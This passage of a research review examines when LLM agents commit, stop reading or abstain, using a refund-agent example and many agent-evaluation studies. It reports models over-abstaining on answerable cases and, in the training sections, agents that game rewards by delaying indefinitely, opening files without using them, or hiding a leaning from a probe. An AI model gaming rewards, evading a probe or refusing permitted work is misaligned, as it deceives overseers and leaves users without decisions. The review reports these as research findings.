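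But runs that have read the same documents will have similar activations. If all ten copies of the refund agent open the letter and then the photograph, their contexts are nearly identical, whether or not any of them has settled on a verdict. Overlap in the retrieved text predicted stability better than the activations did, with a correlation of −0.63. When Mehta and Datta controlled for that overlap, they no longer detected a relationship between activations and stability. The relationship was also absent on the harder half of the questions, where the correlation was −0.02, compared with −0.57 on the easier half.

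Similarity didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones either. Average similarity was 0.903 for questions the agent usually answered correctly and 0.932 for those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, and the two groups overlapped. Similarity also didn't predict whether the ten answers agreed. At most, it indicates that an agent's behaviour has become stable.

Mehta and Datta wanted to separate the effect of shared documents from that of the agent's own processing. They kept everything up to the third step the same and added either an instruction to commit to a reasoning strategy or, for comparison, neutral text of equal length.

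| | Standard agent | Neutral text | Instruction to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity at the fourth step | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Variability in length | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Accuracy | 0.923 | 0.902 | 0.908 |

The instruction reduced variability by 28% compared with the neutral text but didn't improve accuracy. The reduction compared with the standard agent was not statistically significant after correction. The neutral text made the activations more similar without making the runs more stable, so similarity can rise simply because the contexts share more words.

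A monitor that used activations from three partial runs could still predict which questions would produce variable behaviour, with an average score of 0.81. A shop could use the monitor to choose which claims to run again or send to a person. It shouldn't use the monitor to approve claims, because ten agents that all overlooked the serial number would look as stable as ten that checked it.

### From short questions to long reading

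In the studies of reasoning, the model has all its evidence before it starts, so an answer that stops changing halfway through isn't a failure to revise. Scalena and colleagues didn't test agents that use tools, and they note that such tasks may have a different kind of commitment boundary or none.

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave Qwen 0.8B, a tiny model, a question and two documents that supported different answers. A probe predicted which document the model would follow with a score of 0.994 while the model was producing its answer, but did much less well before it began. Even when told to describe any disagreement first, the model mentioned the conflict only 35.3% of the time. The signal for whether it would mention the conflict was in a later layer and was clearest before the answer began. Choosing a source and reporting a conflict seem to be separate processes, so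 a one-sided answer doesn't show that the model failed to register the other side.

The refund agent's credence is already 0.8, so it would not be surprising if a leaning towards approval could be decoded after it sees the photograph. Whether that leaning changes when the agent reads the inspectors' report matters more, and none of these experiments measures such changes over a long sequence of documents.

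In long runs, the harness may replace older history with a summary, and the model then no longer has the activations it computed from the full documents. An early leaning toward an answer can then persist only through the text that remains. If the summary includes "claim looks genuine", the model will process that line again at every later step, but a developer can find and remove it without a probe.

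## Do agents stop reading at the right time, and does reading more help?

The refund agent can stop too early and approve the claim without opening the inspectors' report, or it can keep querying the courier's tracking system long after the results have stopped being useful. Researchers have recorded both mistakes. Reading more doesn't guarantee a better verdict, because a model can find a fact in a long document and still give it almost no weight.

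### Stopping too soon

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, used a new benchmark, SeekBench, to examine 28,493 runs of search agents built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. After each search, a second model judged whether the results were clear and contained enough information. An answer counted as overconfident if none of the agent's searches had returned results that were both clear and sufficient. The original model gave overconfident answers in 63.1% of its runs, and agents trained with reinforcement learning did so in 35.3%.

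According to an appendix, the trained agents answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs, which is much higher than the 35.3% figure. The two figures should match, because an answer ends the run, so an agent that answers before it has sufficient evidence never reaches it. The higher figure may count only runs that ended in an answer. The 35.3% figure is safer to use because it matches the paper's stated definition.

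Even that figure is rough, because the second model judged each set of results against the search query, not the user's question. A refund agent that looks up the delivery date and finds it has sufficient results for that query, but may need much more evidence to decide the claim. The label still correlated with accuracy. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% when they answered with poor evidence. Part of that gap may exist because hard questions lead to both poor search results and wrong answers.

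Newer and larger agents also stop reading early. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, including ones running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on updating a software project's documentation after a code change. In 33.1% of the 1,267 updates the researchers audited, the agent missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with plausible assumptions. In 30.1%, it edited the first suitable page it found and left other affected pages out of date.

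In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what makes an agent stop by analysing 665 runs on AutoLab, a benchmark in which agents spend hours improving code or models and receive a score for nearly every version they submit. The agents themselves ended 66% of the runs, at a median of 32% of the time allowed. In comparisons between runs of the same model on the same task at the same moment, agents were most likely to stop just after submitting work, whether or not the submission had improved their score. The last submission before stopping set a new best only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for other submissions in the same runs.

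Agents that stopped often had more to gain. Runs with nearly the same score that kept going gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline, although the agents that continued may have had better ideas left to try. A long stretch without improvement made the next step less likely to improve the score, but it didn't make the next improvement smaller. The size of that improvement depended on how far the run was below the scores that other runs had reached on that task. By analogy, after three fruitless searches, the refund agent can infer that the next one will probably fail too, but not how much an unopened inspection report could change the verdict.

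An agent may also stop after reading its own notes and never open the original document. Many harnesses save long tool outputs to files for the agent to open as needed. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that required running a chemistry simulator. The simulator wrote a report, and agents could also have it save values they chose to a separate file with more digits. When the harness showed only the report's table of contents, three GPT models left the report unopened in 42% to 60% of runs and usually answered from the separate file. They often cut off the extra digits instead of rounding, for example turning 2.75065 into 2.750 when the right option was 2.751.

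To measure the harm, the researchers continued the same simulations with the report either pasted into the context or left in a file. GPT-5.2 was 9.4 percentage points less accurate when it had to open the file. Telling the models to round correctly didn't help. Telling them to answer from the report almost eliminated the skipping, and models that had seen the right value then answered correctly about 99% of the time. The shop could likewise tell the refund agent to take serial numbers from the inspectors' report, never from its own summary.

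### Searching on after the evidence has run out

The opposite mistake, searching for too long, looks very common at first. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on 830 difficult questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People had already marked which documents were relevant to each question, so the researchers could check whether each search turned up relevant documents. They counted each search, plus any pages the agent opened before the next search, as one episode. Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of episodes added no new evidence.

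Much of this waste is unavoidable in such a test. Each question has about six relevant documents, so at least 24 searches in a run of 30 must add nothing new. A search that returns a familiar document can also be a sensible check. In their first five searches, agents found roughly half of the evidence they would have found by the 25th, and they rarely found later what they had missed early. Capping every run at 20 searches would have kept 86% to 92% of each agent's accuracy, assuming that the agent would have given the same answer when cut off.

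Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as successful ones, and most of the extra length came after the last useful search. Between 48% and 64% of these failed runs never found a document that contained the answer. Liu, Mao and colleagues therefore describe much of the extra searching as rational, because the agent still lacks an answer. A different query would help it more than stopping. Stopping rules could save more for agents that had found such a document, because 58% to 74% of their later episodes added nothing.

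Searching more didn't make agents more accurate overall. The best agent, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% of questions correctly with a median of 14 searches, while gpt-oss-120b answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33. Finding a document with the answer mattered far more. On the 366 questions where some agents found one and others didn't, the agents that did were right 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2%.

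Agents tend to stop when they have what looks like a finished answer and continue when they don't, which may explain these results, though none of the studies tests this directly. The refund agent may leave four files unread because the photograph of the cracked machine already seems to justify approval. If the tracking system is broken, the agent may keep searching until its budget runs out because it has nothing to base a conclusion on.

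### Judging a source useless and searching it anyway

An agent might keep using a broken tool because it doesn't notice that the results are useless. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested this by controlling when a search tool failed. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts needed to answer it. The agent had eight actions. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question. In some runs the tool always worked or always failed. In others it recovered after one, two or three failures, or started failing at the third result, so neither quitting at once nor persisting to the end was always right.

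After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy to rate the result in one word, "useful" or "useless". The agent never saw the question or the reply, so neither could affect what it did next. Every model whose judgments they recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most models also recognized a relevant paragraph when they first retrieved it, so they weren't calling everything useless.

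After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they usually kept searching until they had no actions left. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of them at that point. When the harness forced it to answer then, it was right on 114.

The models may have rated the results as useless but the next search as likely to work. The researchers asked further copies of the models to estimate the chance of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. The models' estimates were wrong in different directions, and their actions didn't follow the estimates. Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates favoured answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them.

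An agent that does stop after many useless results may still be ignoring them. Suppose it always answers after its fifth search. It will answer after five failures and never after two, which looks like a response to the failures, but it is only counting steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions at the same step:

Δ = *P*(answer | every result so far judged useless) − *P*(answer | latest result judged useless, an earlier one judged useful).

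The agent that always stops after five searches has a Δ of zero. Stopping because useless results have piled up makes Δ positive. A negative Δ means the agent answers more often when it has found something useful earlier, which can be reasonable. The researchers used a second statistical model to separate that effect from the effect of a longer run of useless results. For the three smaller open models, each further useless result changed the probability of answering by −0.02 to −0.01, so they weren't stopping in response to the run.

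The researchers then tried three changes. One prompt stated the number of actions left and warned that an unanswered question counted as wrong. Another told the agents to answer after five useless results in a row. In the third, the harness enforced that rule by removing every option except answering. The table gives Δ for each change.

| Model | No extra help | Budget stated | Rule stated | Rule enforced |
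|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

When a tool was failing and the budget was stated, the three smaller models gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last action. When the researchers doubled the budget, the typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and the models made about twice as many tool calls but gave no more correct answers. Stating the rule partly worked for two of the four models and didn't work for the others. Showing the smaller models a running count of their own useless judgments didn't make them stop in response to it either.

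More capable models have a similar problem. Only Claude Sonnet 5 based its stopping partly on the evidence without help, and it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions when the tool kept failing, but it also answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions when the tool would have recovered after two failures.

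The enforced rule produces a positive Δ by design, so the better test is whether it improves success. It raised average success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points in the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, and doubling the budget no longer changed when they answered. Several models were at least as accurate when told their budget instead, so the enforced rule's main advantage is that the agent doesn't use every available search. Like Wald's test, the rule sets a threshold for when to stop gathering evidence and act, but it counts results instead of weighing them.

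These gains came largely from answers the models remembered, since the questions concerned public facts. The refund agent can't remember whether a customer's machine arrived cracked, so forcing it to decide would only produce a guess. An experiment with a backup search tool is closer to its situation. When the main tool kept failing, Llama-3.1-8B had switched to the backup by the fourth action on only 17% of questions. Disabling the main tool after five useless results made the switch depend on the evidence. The shop's harness could do the same with the courier's tracking system, then direct the agent to the remaining files or pass the claim to a person. The shop would have to set a separate limit for each tool, because a limit of five can cut off a tool just before it recovers.

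### When more text weakens a fact

An agent that stops at the right time may still have read too much irrelevant material for the important fact to count. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, measured this with the annual reports of twelve American companies. They wrote one paragraph about a specific risk for each company, such as a loan condition it was close to breaching. A model read a short version of the report with that paragraph, or with one of five harmless paragraphs of the same length in its place, and recommended buying or selling the shares. The influence of the risk was

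influence = probability of "sell" with the risk − average probability of "sell" with the harmless paragraphs.

Liu and Liu then added accounting and legal text unrelated to the company. At 2,000 tokens, the risk raised the probability that Qwen3.5-9B would recommend selling by 3.2 percentage points. The effect fell to 0.5 points at 8,000 tokens and 0.4 at 128,000, about what an irrelevant paragraph could produce. Yet when they asked the model directly about the risk described in the report, it answered correctly for all twelve companies at every length.

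At full length, the model still ranked worse risks above milder ones fairly well, but the gap in its recommendation between the mildest and the most severe risk shrank from 23 points to 4. For a larger model with 27 billion parameters, the effect fell from 10.5 points to 3.4 at 128,000 tokens. The point estimates for a commercial model, qwen3.8-max, fell by about half, but that decline wasn't statistically significant.

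Good's theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that irrelevant text leaves a credence unchanged. A refund agent that reads forty unrelated claims to be thorough may approve the refund even though it can still quote the mismatched serial number. A folder of six short files is much less risky, although the 9B model had already lost most of the effect at 8,000 tokens.

With the full report still in context, asking the model what it said about the risk, including the amounts, and placing the answer beside the final question raised the paragraph's effect at 128,000 tokens to 8.5 points. A restatement written by the researchers in the same form worked about as well. Moving the paragraph to within 1,000 tokens of the decision didn't restore its influence in long texts, and neither did repeating it word for word just before the decision, which had an effect of only 1.3 points.

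The worst results came when the model took brief notes on each section of the report and then decided from the notes alone. Its notes omitted the risk for every company, so the risk had no effect even at 2,000 tokens. More reasoning didn't help either. In qwen3.8-max, it didn't restore the risk's effect in full-length reports, and it weakened the effect in short ones.

A larger effect on the recommendation may not make it more accurate, however, since nobody knows how much each risk should have moved it. The 8.5-point effect is well over twice that of the same paragraph in the short report without a restatement, and asking about one risk may make the model give it too much weight. If the harness asks the refund agent only about the serial number just before the decision, the agent may neglect the courier's note. The harness could instead ask the agent the same questions about every claim,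 covering facts that could support the customer and facts that could count against her.

### Does waiting make a diagnosis more accurate?

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) more directly tested the value of waiting. Its benchmark, Safe-Psych, contains 1,048 patient records from a Romanian psychiatric hospital, each divided into up to five sections, from the first symptoms to test results and other illnesses. Two psychiatrists marked the earliest section at which there was enough information for a diagnosis, or recorded that there was never enough. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, received one section at a time. They could diagnose, ask for more information or abstain, and a diagnosis ended the case.

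Without instructions to ask or abstain, the models made the vast majority of their diagnoses before the point the psychiatrists had marked. At the first section, GPT-5.4 asked for more information in only about a quarter of the cases that needed it. Diagnoses made on time were more accurate than premature ones, whether the researchers scored the exact diagnosis or only the broad type of disorder.

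This comparison can't show how much waiting helps, because the two groups contain different patients. No diagnosis is premature if the first section is enough to make it, so the on-time group includes the patients whose illness was obvious from the start.

Suppose the refund agent decides every claim after reading only the customer's letter. In 100 claims the letter is enough, and the agent gets 90 right. Another 100 claims also require the inspectors' report. The agent gets 60 of these right, and reading the report would not have corrected any of the other 40. Its premature verdicts are less accurate than its on-time ones because those claims are harder. Difficulty clearly matters in Safe-Psych too, since the models were less accurate on cases where the two psychiatrists had disagreed.

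A comparison on the same patients avoids this problem. The models were more accurate when they received the whole record at once than when they received it in sections. The cases were equally difficult in both conditions, so the most likely reason is that the models given sections usually diagnosed before seeing the rest. Receiving the record in pieces may also have hurt performance, as splitting up instructions did in the experiments by Laban and colleagues. To separate these two effects, a researcher could require a model to read every section before diagnosing and compare its accuracy with that of the same model given the whole record at once.

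Telling the models to diagnose only when the evidence was sufficient delayed their diagnoses and reduced premature ones. But they also failed to diagnose many patients whose records contained enough information, and they were still less accurate than with the full record. Even when they had the full record and could abstain, most models diagnosed over 60% of the patients for whom the psychiatrists thought no diagnosis was justified. Mistral-3.1-24B did this less often, but it abstained on nearly 60% of the patients it could have diagnosed. A shop that gave its refund agent the same instruction might pay fewer invalid claims but leave many valid ones undecided.

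## How suspended judgment could be trained

The easiest way to make an agent wait for enough evidence is to instruct it to. In the psychiatric cases, that instruction reduced premature diagnoses, but it also left patients undiagnosed when their records contained enough evidence to diagnose them. Training takes more work, but it can reward a model for waiting only when the evidence is insufficient. The difficulty is finding rewards and examples that don't teach the model just to be slow or vague.

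### What a safety prompt leaves unrepaired

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, gave five models medical exam questions, half of which had the correct option removed. The models could abstain, but on questions with no correct option they still chose an answer about 70% of the time. That rate fell to about 48% with a safety prompt that instructed them to abstain unless they were highly confident and added, "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess."

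The models also answered 191 queries that physicians had written to provoke unsafe advice. A response failed if another model judged that it was confident when it should instead have asked for information, expressed doubt, sent the patient to urgent care or refused. The table gives the percentage of responses that failed before and after the safety prompt.

| Model | US exam questions with no correct option | Physicians' adversarial queries |
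|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64 → 42 | 74 → 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 → 65 | 59 → 51 |
| Grok 3 | 75 → 29 | 90 → 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 → 48 | 77 → 62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 → 53 | 91 → 82 |

Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the exam questions and best on the adversarial queries, so willingness to withhold judgment doesn't seem to be one general trait. Grok 3 improved most on the exam questions but became less accurate on the ones it could have answered. The other four models lost only about one point of accuracy on those.

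Neither test quite measures whether a model waits for more evidence. The exam questions had no further evidence to wait for, so they measure whether a model can reject a bad list of options. In one adversarial query, a physician described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes discharging the child. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the discharge under both prompts, even though they already had sufficient evidence against it.

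Ordinary health questions are closer to the refund agent's situation. When a question lacked important context but showed no signs of danger, the models answered without asking for more 73% to 96% of the time under the ordinary prompt. When the missing context came with signs of urgency, they failed to urge appropriate care only 5% to 36% of the time. A refund agent with the same habit would take care with suspicious claims but often decide ordinary-looking ones, such as one with a convincing photograph, without asking for more evidence. Handler and colleagues conclude that developers need training objectives that reward abstention.

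### What a reward for "not yet" teaches

Reinforcement learning often rewards a model only for right answers. A guess then never scores lower than an abstention, so the model learns to guess. To change this, a developer can give +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a value *r* for "not yet".

Suppose the agent makes this choice only once, and its credence in its best answer is *p*. Answering has an expected reward of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so the agent should answer only if 2*p* − 1 > *r*, which means

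*p* > (1 + *r*) / 2.

At *r* = 0.2, the agent answers when its credence is above 0.6. To raise that threshold to 0.75, the developer would set *r* to 0.5.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with this reward on four-option medical questions, giving a score of *r* for "I don't know".

| *r* | Credence needed to answer | Granite-3.3-2B abstained | Qwen-3-4B abstained |
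|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

The results fit the formula. The best of four options always has a credence of at least 0.25, so abstaining at *r* = −0.5 can't have a higher expected reward than answering, and neither model abstained. At *r* = 0.3, Qwen was right on 82% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 67.5% when it had to answer everything. Its average reward was 0.50. It would have been 0.35 if Qwen had answered every question with its original accuracy, and 0.30 if it had never answered.

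Granite abstained on every question at the same *r*. It had been right only 47% of the time before training, so answering everything would have earned slightly less than zero. For a model that can't tell which questions it knows, never answering is the best policy. The same reward can therefore teach one model discretion and another silence. (The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in these figures mean little.)

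A reward also can't strengthen a behaviour that never occurs. On open-ended maths problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know", and reinforcement learning at *r* = −0.25 didn't change that. Jha and colleagues then trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After further reinforcement learning, wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, but right answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

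### Why paying for every delay fails

An agent reading a folder chooses after every file whether to answer or wait. If each "not yet" gives a reward of *r* and the agent can continue, it always gets more reward by saying "not yet" once more before giving the same answer. At *r* = 0.2, five delays give as much reward as a certain right answer, and the agent can still answer afterwards. It would therefore wait until the last step allowed, or never answer if there were no limit. Discounting later rewards by a factor γ per step prevents this only if the discount is steep. Even an agent certain of its answer gains by waiting if *r* + γ > 1, so at *r* = 0.2 it still gains by waiting at any γ above 0.8.

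One solution is to charge the agent a cost *c* for each document instead of paying it to wait. Suppose the refund agent earns +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and its credence that the claim is valid is 0.7. Approving now has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If it reads the courier's delivery note first, approves when the note is favourable and rejects otherwise, it can expect

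(0.63 + 0.24) − (0.06 + 0.07) = 0.74.

Reading the note is worth 0.34, so the agent should open it if the penalty for doing so is less than that. It should give its verdict once no unread file is worth opening.

The other solution is to give the reward *r* once, for an action that ends the task, such as referring the claim to a person. Delaying then neither raises nor lowers the agent's reward, so a developer who wants short runs still needs a penalty per document.

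*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single reward, *r*, for abstaining in models that reason step by step. The model abstains as soon as the expected reward from continuing falls below *r*. A small network estimates this expected reward from the model's activations. On difficult maths problems, Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When the rule made it abstain on 90% of problems, it was right on 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for the other methods tested.

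The rule can make the model stop too early, because it calculates the value of continuing as if the model could never abstain later. Suppose the refund agent's credence is 0.5, *r* is 0.2, and one unread file has a 15% chance of settling the case and otherwise changes nothing. If the agent had to give a verdict after reading the file, its expected value would be 0.15, which is less than *r*, so under the rule it refers the claim now. But it could read the file and then refer the claim if the file didn't help, which has an expected value of 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32. Davidov and colleagues show that a rule that waits until a fixed point can beat theirs when reasoning that looked hopeless gets back on track.

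### Practising on incomplete conversations

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, trained models not to guess early when users reveal a task in pieces, as Laban and colleagues had seen them do. In most training conversations, the model received every piece, and a reward of 1 if its last response solved the problem. In the others, the simulated user stopped before revealing everything, and the model received a reward of 1 if its last response contained the word "Abstain". The reward came only at the end, so the model received nothing for waiting at earlier turns. Its earlier responses stayed in the context, so a bad early guess could lower its final reward.

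At first, a model rarely succeeds in long conversations, so it has little to learn from them. Li and colleagues therefore began by giving the model each complete problem in a single message and recording its average reward. They then split each problem into two pieces and added another piece, up to a total of five, whenever the average reward reached 80% of that first figure. When they skipped this curriculum, both accuracy and abstention improved less.

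Training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on tasks given in pieces from 62.6% to 75.1% of its accuracy when given all the pieces in one message. The model also abstained on 73.4% of incomplete tasks, up from 33.5%. It trained only on maths and code, but its accuracy on database queries given in pieces also rose, from 46.1% to 63.2%.

The proportion of incomplete conversations in training was critical. Let *m* be that proportion and *a* the model's accuracy on complete problems. A model that can't tell complete problems from incomplete ones scores (1 − *m*)*a* on average by always answering and *m* by always abstaining, so it should always abstain if *a* is below *m* / (1 − *m*). The table shows this break-even accuracy beside the results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

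| Incomplete conversations in training | Break-even accuracy | Accuracy in pieces, relative to one message | Abstained on incomplete tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 0 | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 0.43 | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 27.4% | 92.8% |

When the training data contained no incomplete conversations, the model solved more problems than before training but abstained less. When half the conversations were incomplete, it abstained on nearly every incomplete problem and lost most of its ability to finish a task. Its accuracy began to fall when around 30% were incomplete. The break-even calculation could explain this, since before training the model solved 44% of maths problems and 15% of coding problems presented in pieces.

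An incomplete maths problem often has no answer, but the refund agent can always produce a plausible verdict from the letter and the photograph alone. It therefore needs to learn which missing documents could change the verdict.

### Pairs that differ in one piece of evidence

*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) teaches this more directly. The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters to decide when a doctor has asked a patient enough questions. After each question and answer in a simulated consultation, another model tried 50 times to diagnose the patient from the conversation so far. When one exchange raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, the researchers labelled the conversation up to that point "stop".

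They then made a second version of each of these conversations, in which GPT-4o replaced the last question until the success rate fell below 30%. They labelled this version "continue". The two versions had the same number of questions and differed only in the last exchange, so the model couldn't learn to tell them apart by counting questions. GPT-4o also wrote an explanation for each label, which the model learned to produce before its decision. With some earlier stretches of conversation added, the training set had about 4,800 examples, four fifths of them labelled "continue".

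The trained model stopped at better moments than a fixed rule that asked the same average number of questions. Training on randomly chosen conversations with the same labels worked much less well. In the examples Liu and colleagues examined, the model trained this way became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. The search agent KARL may have learned a similar shortcut from its rewards.

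The benefit of the written explanations was less clear than that of the pairs. On 102 new conversations, half of them altered versions of the other half, the model trained on pairs without explanations made the right decision 85% of the time. The model trained with explanations was right 66% of the time, compared with 57% before training. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model trained without explanations had overfitted to this kind of example.

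CaRT's labels depend on whether a diagnosis turns out to be right. If a claim is valid, the letter and photograph will usually lead the refund agent to the right verdict, so the label would be "stop" even though the agent has not checked the serial number. To correct this, the developer needs invalid claims with equally convincing letters and photographs, where stopping at the same point leads to the wrong verdict.

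### Questions that no evidence can settle

A large amount of irrelevant data can also make a model more likely to answer. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a probability, search the web, or decline on the grounds that nobody could know. They gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of technical indicators. In a separate experiment, invented numbers had nearly the same effect as real ones. Models gave a probability in 36.8% of cases with a fully invented panel, 37.6% with a real one, and 24.5% with a much shorter one.

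Most of this "commitment" was mild, though. Counting only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% lowers the figure for the full panel from 54.0% to 7.5%. The effect also varied between models. In the experiment with invented panels, four models never gave a probability, three nearly always did, and three Claude models accounted for most of the change.

A specific instruction to decide, before acting, whether the question was knowable cut the 54.0% figure to 10.2%, while advice of the same length to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%.

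Aggarwal then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unanswerable cases included a detailed but useless panel. Each of these had a matching case in which the panel settled the question, so the model couldn't succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel. After training, the model gave no probabilities on the 40 original share-price questions at any level of evidence, but it still answered every question that the panels could settle.

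The model might have learned only to decline questions about the future. To check, Aggarwal asked it answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now would ring before the hour, and unanswerable questions about the present, such as whether a covered die showed at least a six. The model declined all the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones.

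The training worked only when the response format let the model reason. When the format required just a decision and a probability, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%, depending on the training run. The models also often called a search tool that couldn't help. One model, trained on a slightly smaller set, gave a probability for all 48 unanswerable questions about cryptocurrency prices and the weather. A shop could undo the training in the same way if it made its refund agent reply with a single word to simplify its software.

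No tool call could answer Aggarwal's questions, so declining was the right action even when the model had a search tool. The refund agent, however, can open the file that contains its missing evidence. If it were trained only on cases like Aggarwal's, it might learn to pass a claim to a person without reading the inspectors' report.

### Training against biased search and order effects

An agent can wait as long as it should and still look only for evidence that supports its first guess. Jhaveri and colleagues tried to train models out of the habit of testing number triples that fit their current guess. They first prompted models to pick one property of the previous triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. For example, a model that had just tried 8-10-12 might try 12-10-8. This prompt and a similar one raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% in models with built-in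 reasoning, but had mixed effects in models without it.

To make the habit permanent, the researchers recorded 1,600 games played under the first prompt, with 45 tests in each, and trained the model to propose the same tests without the prompt. They included games that the model had failed to solve, because they wanted to teach it how to test a guess, not which rules to guess. The trained models did about as well as the prompted ones. They also improved at finding which objects switch on a machine, although prompting worked better on that task.

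The training also helped on maths competition problems, where the models could retry after each wrong answer. The 8-billion-parameter model eventually solved 60% of one set, compared with 33% without the training, but a larger model's gain from 73% to 80% could be due to chance. However, the researchers told the models whenever an answer was wrong, while the refund agent has to suspect its own mistake without being told.

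Training a model to handle document order takes a different kind of example. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model five documents in all 120 possible orders and recorded its activations just before each answer. They grouped similar activations and generated one answer per group instead of all 120. If the model was right in some orders and wrong in others, they trained it to prefer its most common right answer to its most common wrong one. If it was wrong in every order, they trained it to prefer the right answer to "I don't know" when a document held that answer, and to prefer "I don't know" when none did.

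The training reduced the effect of order but left much of it. In tests on Llama-3-8B with the key document fixed in first position, reordering the others produced a wrong answer 50.8% of the time before training and 28.3% after. With the key document last, the figure fell only from 84.4% to 73.0%. The model also abstained on just 22% of questions it couldn't answer from memory or the documents. A developer who used this method on the refund agent would have to sample from the 720 possible orders of its six files, and would still need to check for order effects after training.

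In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to keep its probabilities from drifting as it answered the same question repeatedly. That could help an agent that rereads its own notes, but a model that ignored new evidence would look stable too.

### When the model learns only to look careful

A refund agent rewarded for opening files can open all six and ignore their contents. A developer can encourage it to use what it reads by rewarding correct verdicts on paired folders. Suppose two folders are identical except that the serial number in the inspectors' report matches the order in only one, so the correct verdicts differ. If a correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1, an agent that ignores the report gives the same verdict on both and averages zero, however many files it opens. An agent that uses the report can earn +1 on each.

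A model can also learn to hedge while leaning strongly towards an answer. The reward used by Li and colleagues checks only whether the word "Abstain" appears, and none of these methods trains a model to hold no view. A developer could use a probe to detect and penalize a leaning, but the model might then learn to represent it in a form that the probe misses. A leaning is also harmless if the agent still reads fairly and revises when it should. It is safer to reward the agent for a correct final verdict. The training set should include folders where the early files point one way and the later ones decisively the other, along with folders where the early files are right. Without the second kind, the agent may learn to distrust whatever it reads first.

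Training models to state their confidence requires similar care. Aggarwal's training examples contained only two probabilities, 10% and 90%. When the response format allowed no reasoning, the trained models stated an average confidence of 84% on answerable questions but were right 57% of the time.

The opposite failure is to withhold a verdict when the evidence is already decisive. On the 11 questions that the panel could settle and whose answer was yes, Aggarwal's trained model gave a probability of exactly 50% four times when it saw two prices and nine times when it saw the full panel. In at least one case, it had just reached the right answer in its reasoning. A badly balanced test can hide this failure. Aggarwal had set a target score of 42 for right actions minus wrong ones, then found that a model that always declined to answer would score 50, because three quarters of the questions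 were unanswerable.

None of these studies tested the combination proposed here for the refund agent. The developer would build pairs of folders that differ in one decisive document, and change the order of the files between attempts. The agent would choose which files to open, with a small penalty for each, and earn a reward for the right verdict. It could also refer a claim to a person for a single, smaller reward. About a tenth of the folders would be impossible to decide. That proportion worked best for Li and colleagues, but the best figure for refunds could be very different. The harness would still enforce a limit on useless results to deal with broken tools.

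The decisive document would have to vary from pair to pair. If it were always the inspectors' report, the agent could earn nearly the full reward by reading only that report. It would then approve a claim with a matching serial number even if the order record showed that the shop had already refunded the customer.

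## How suspended judgment could be tested in reading tasks

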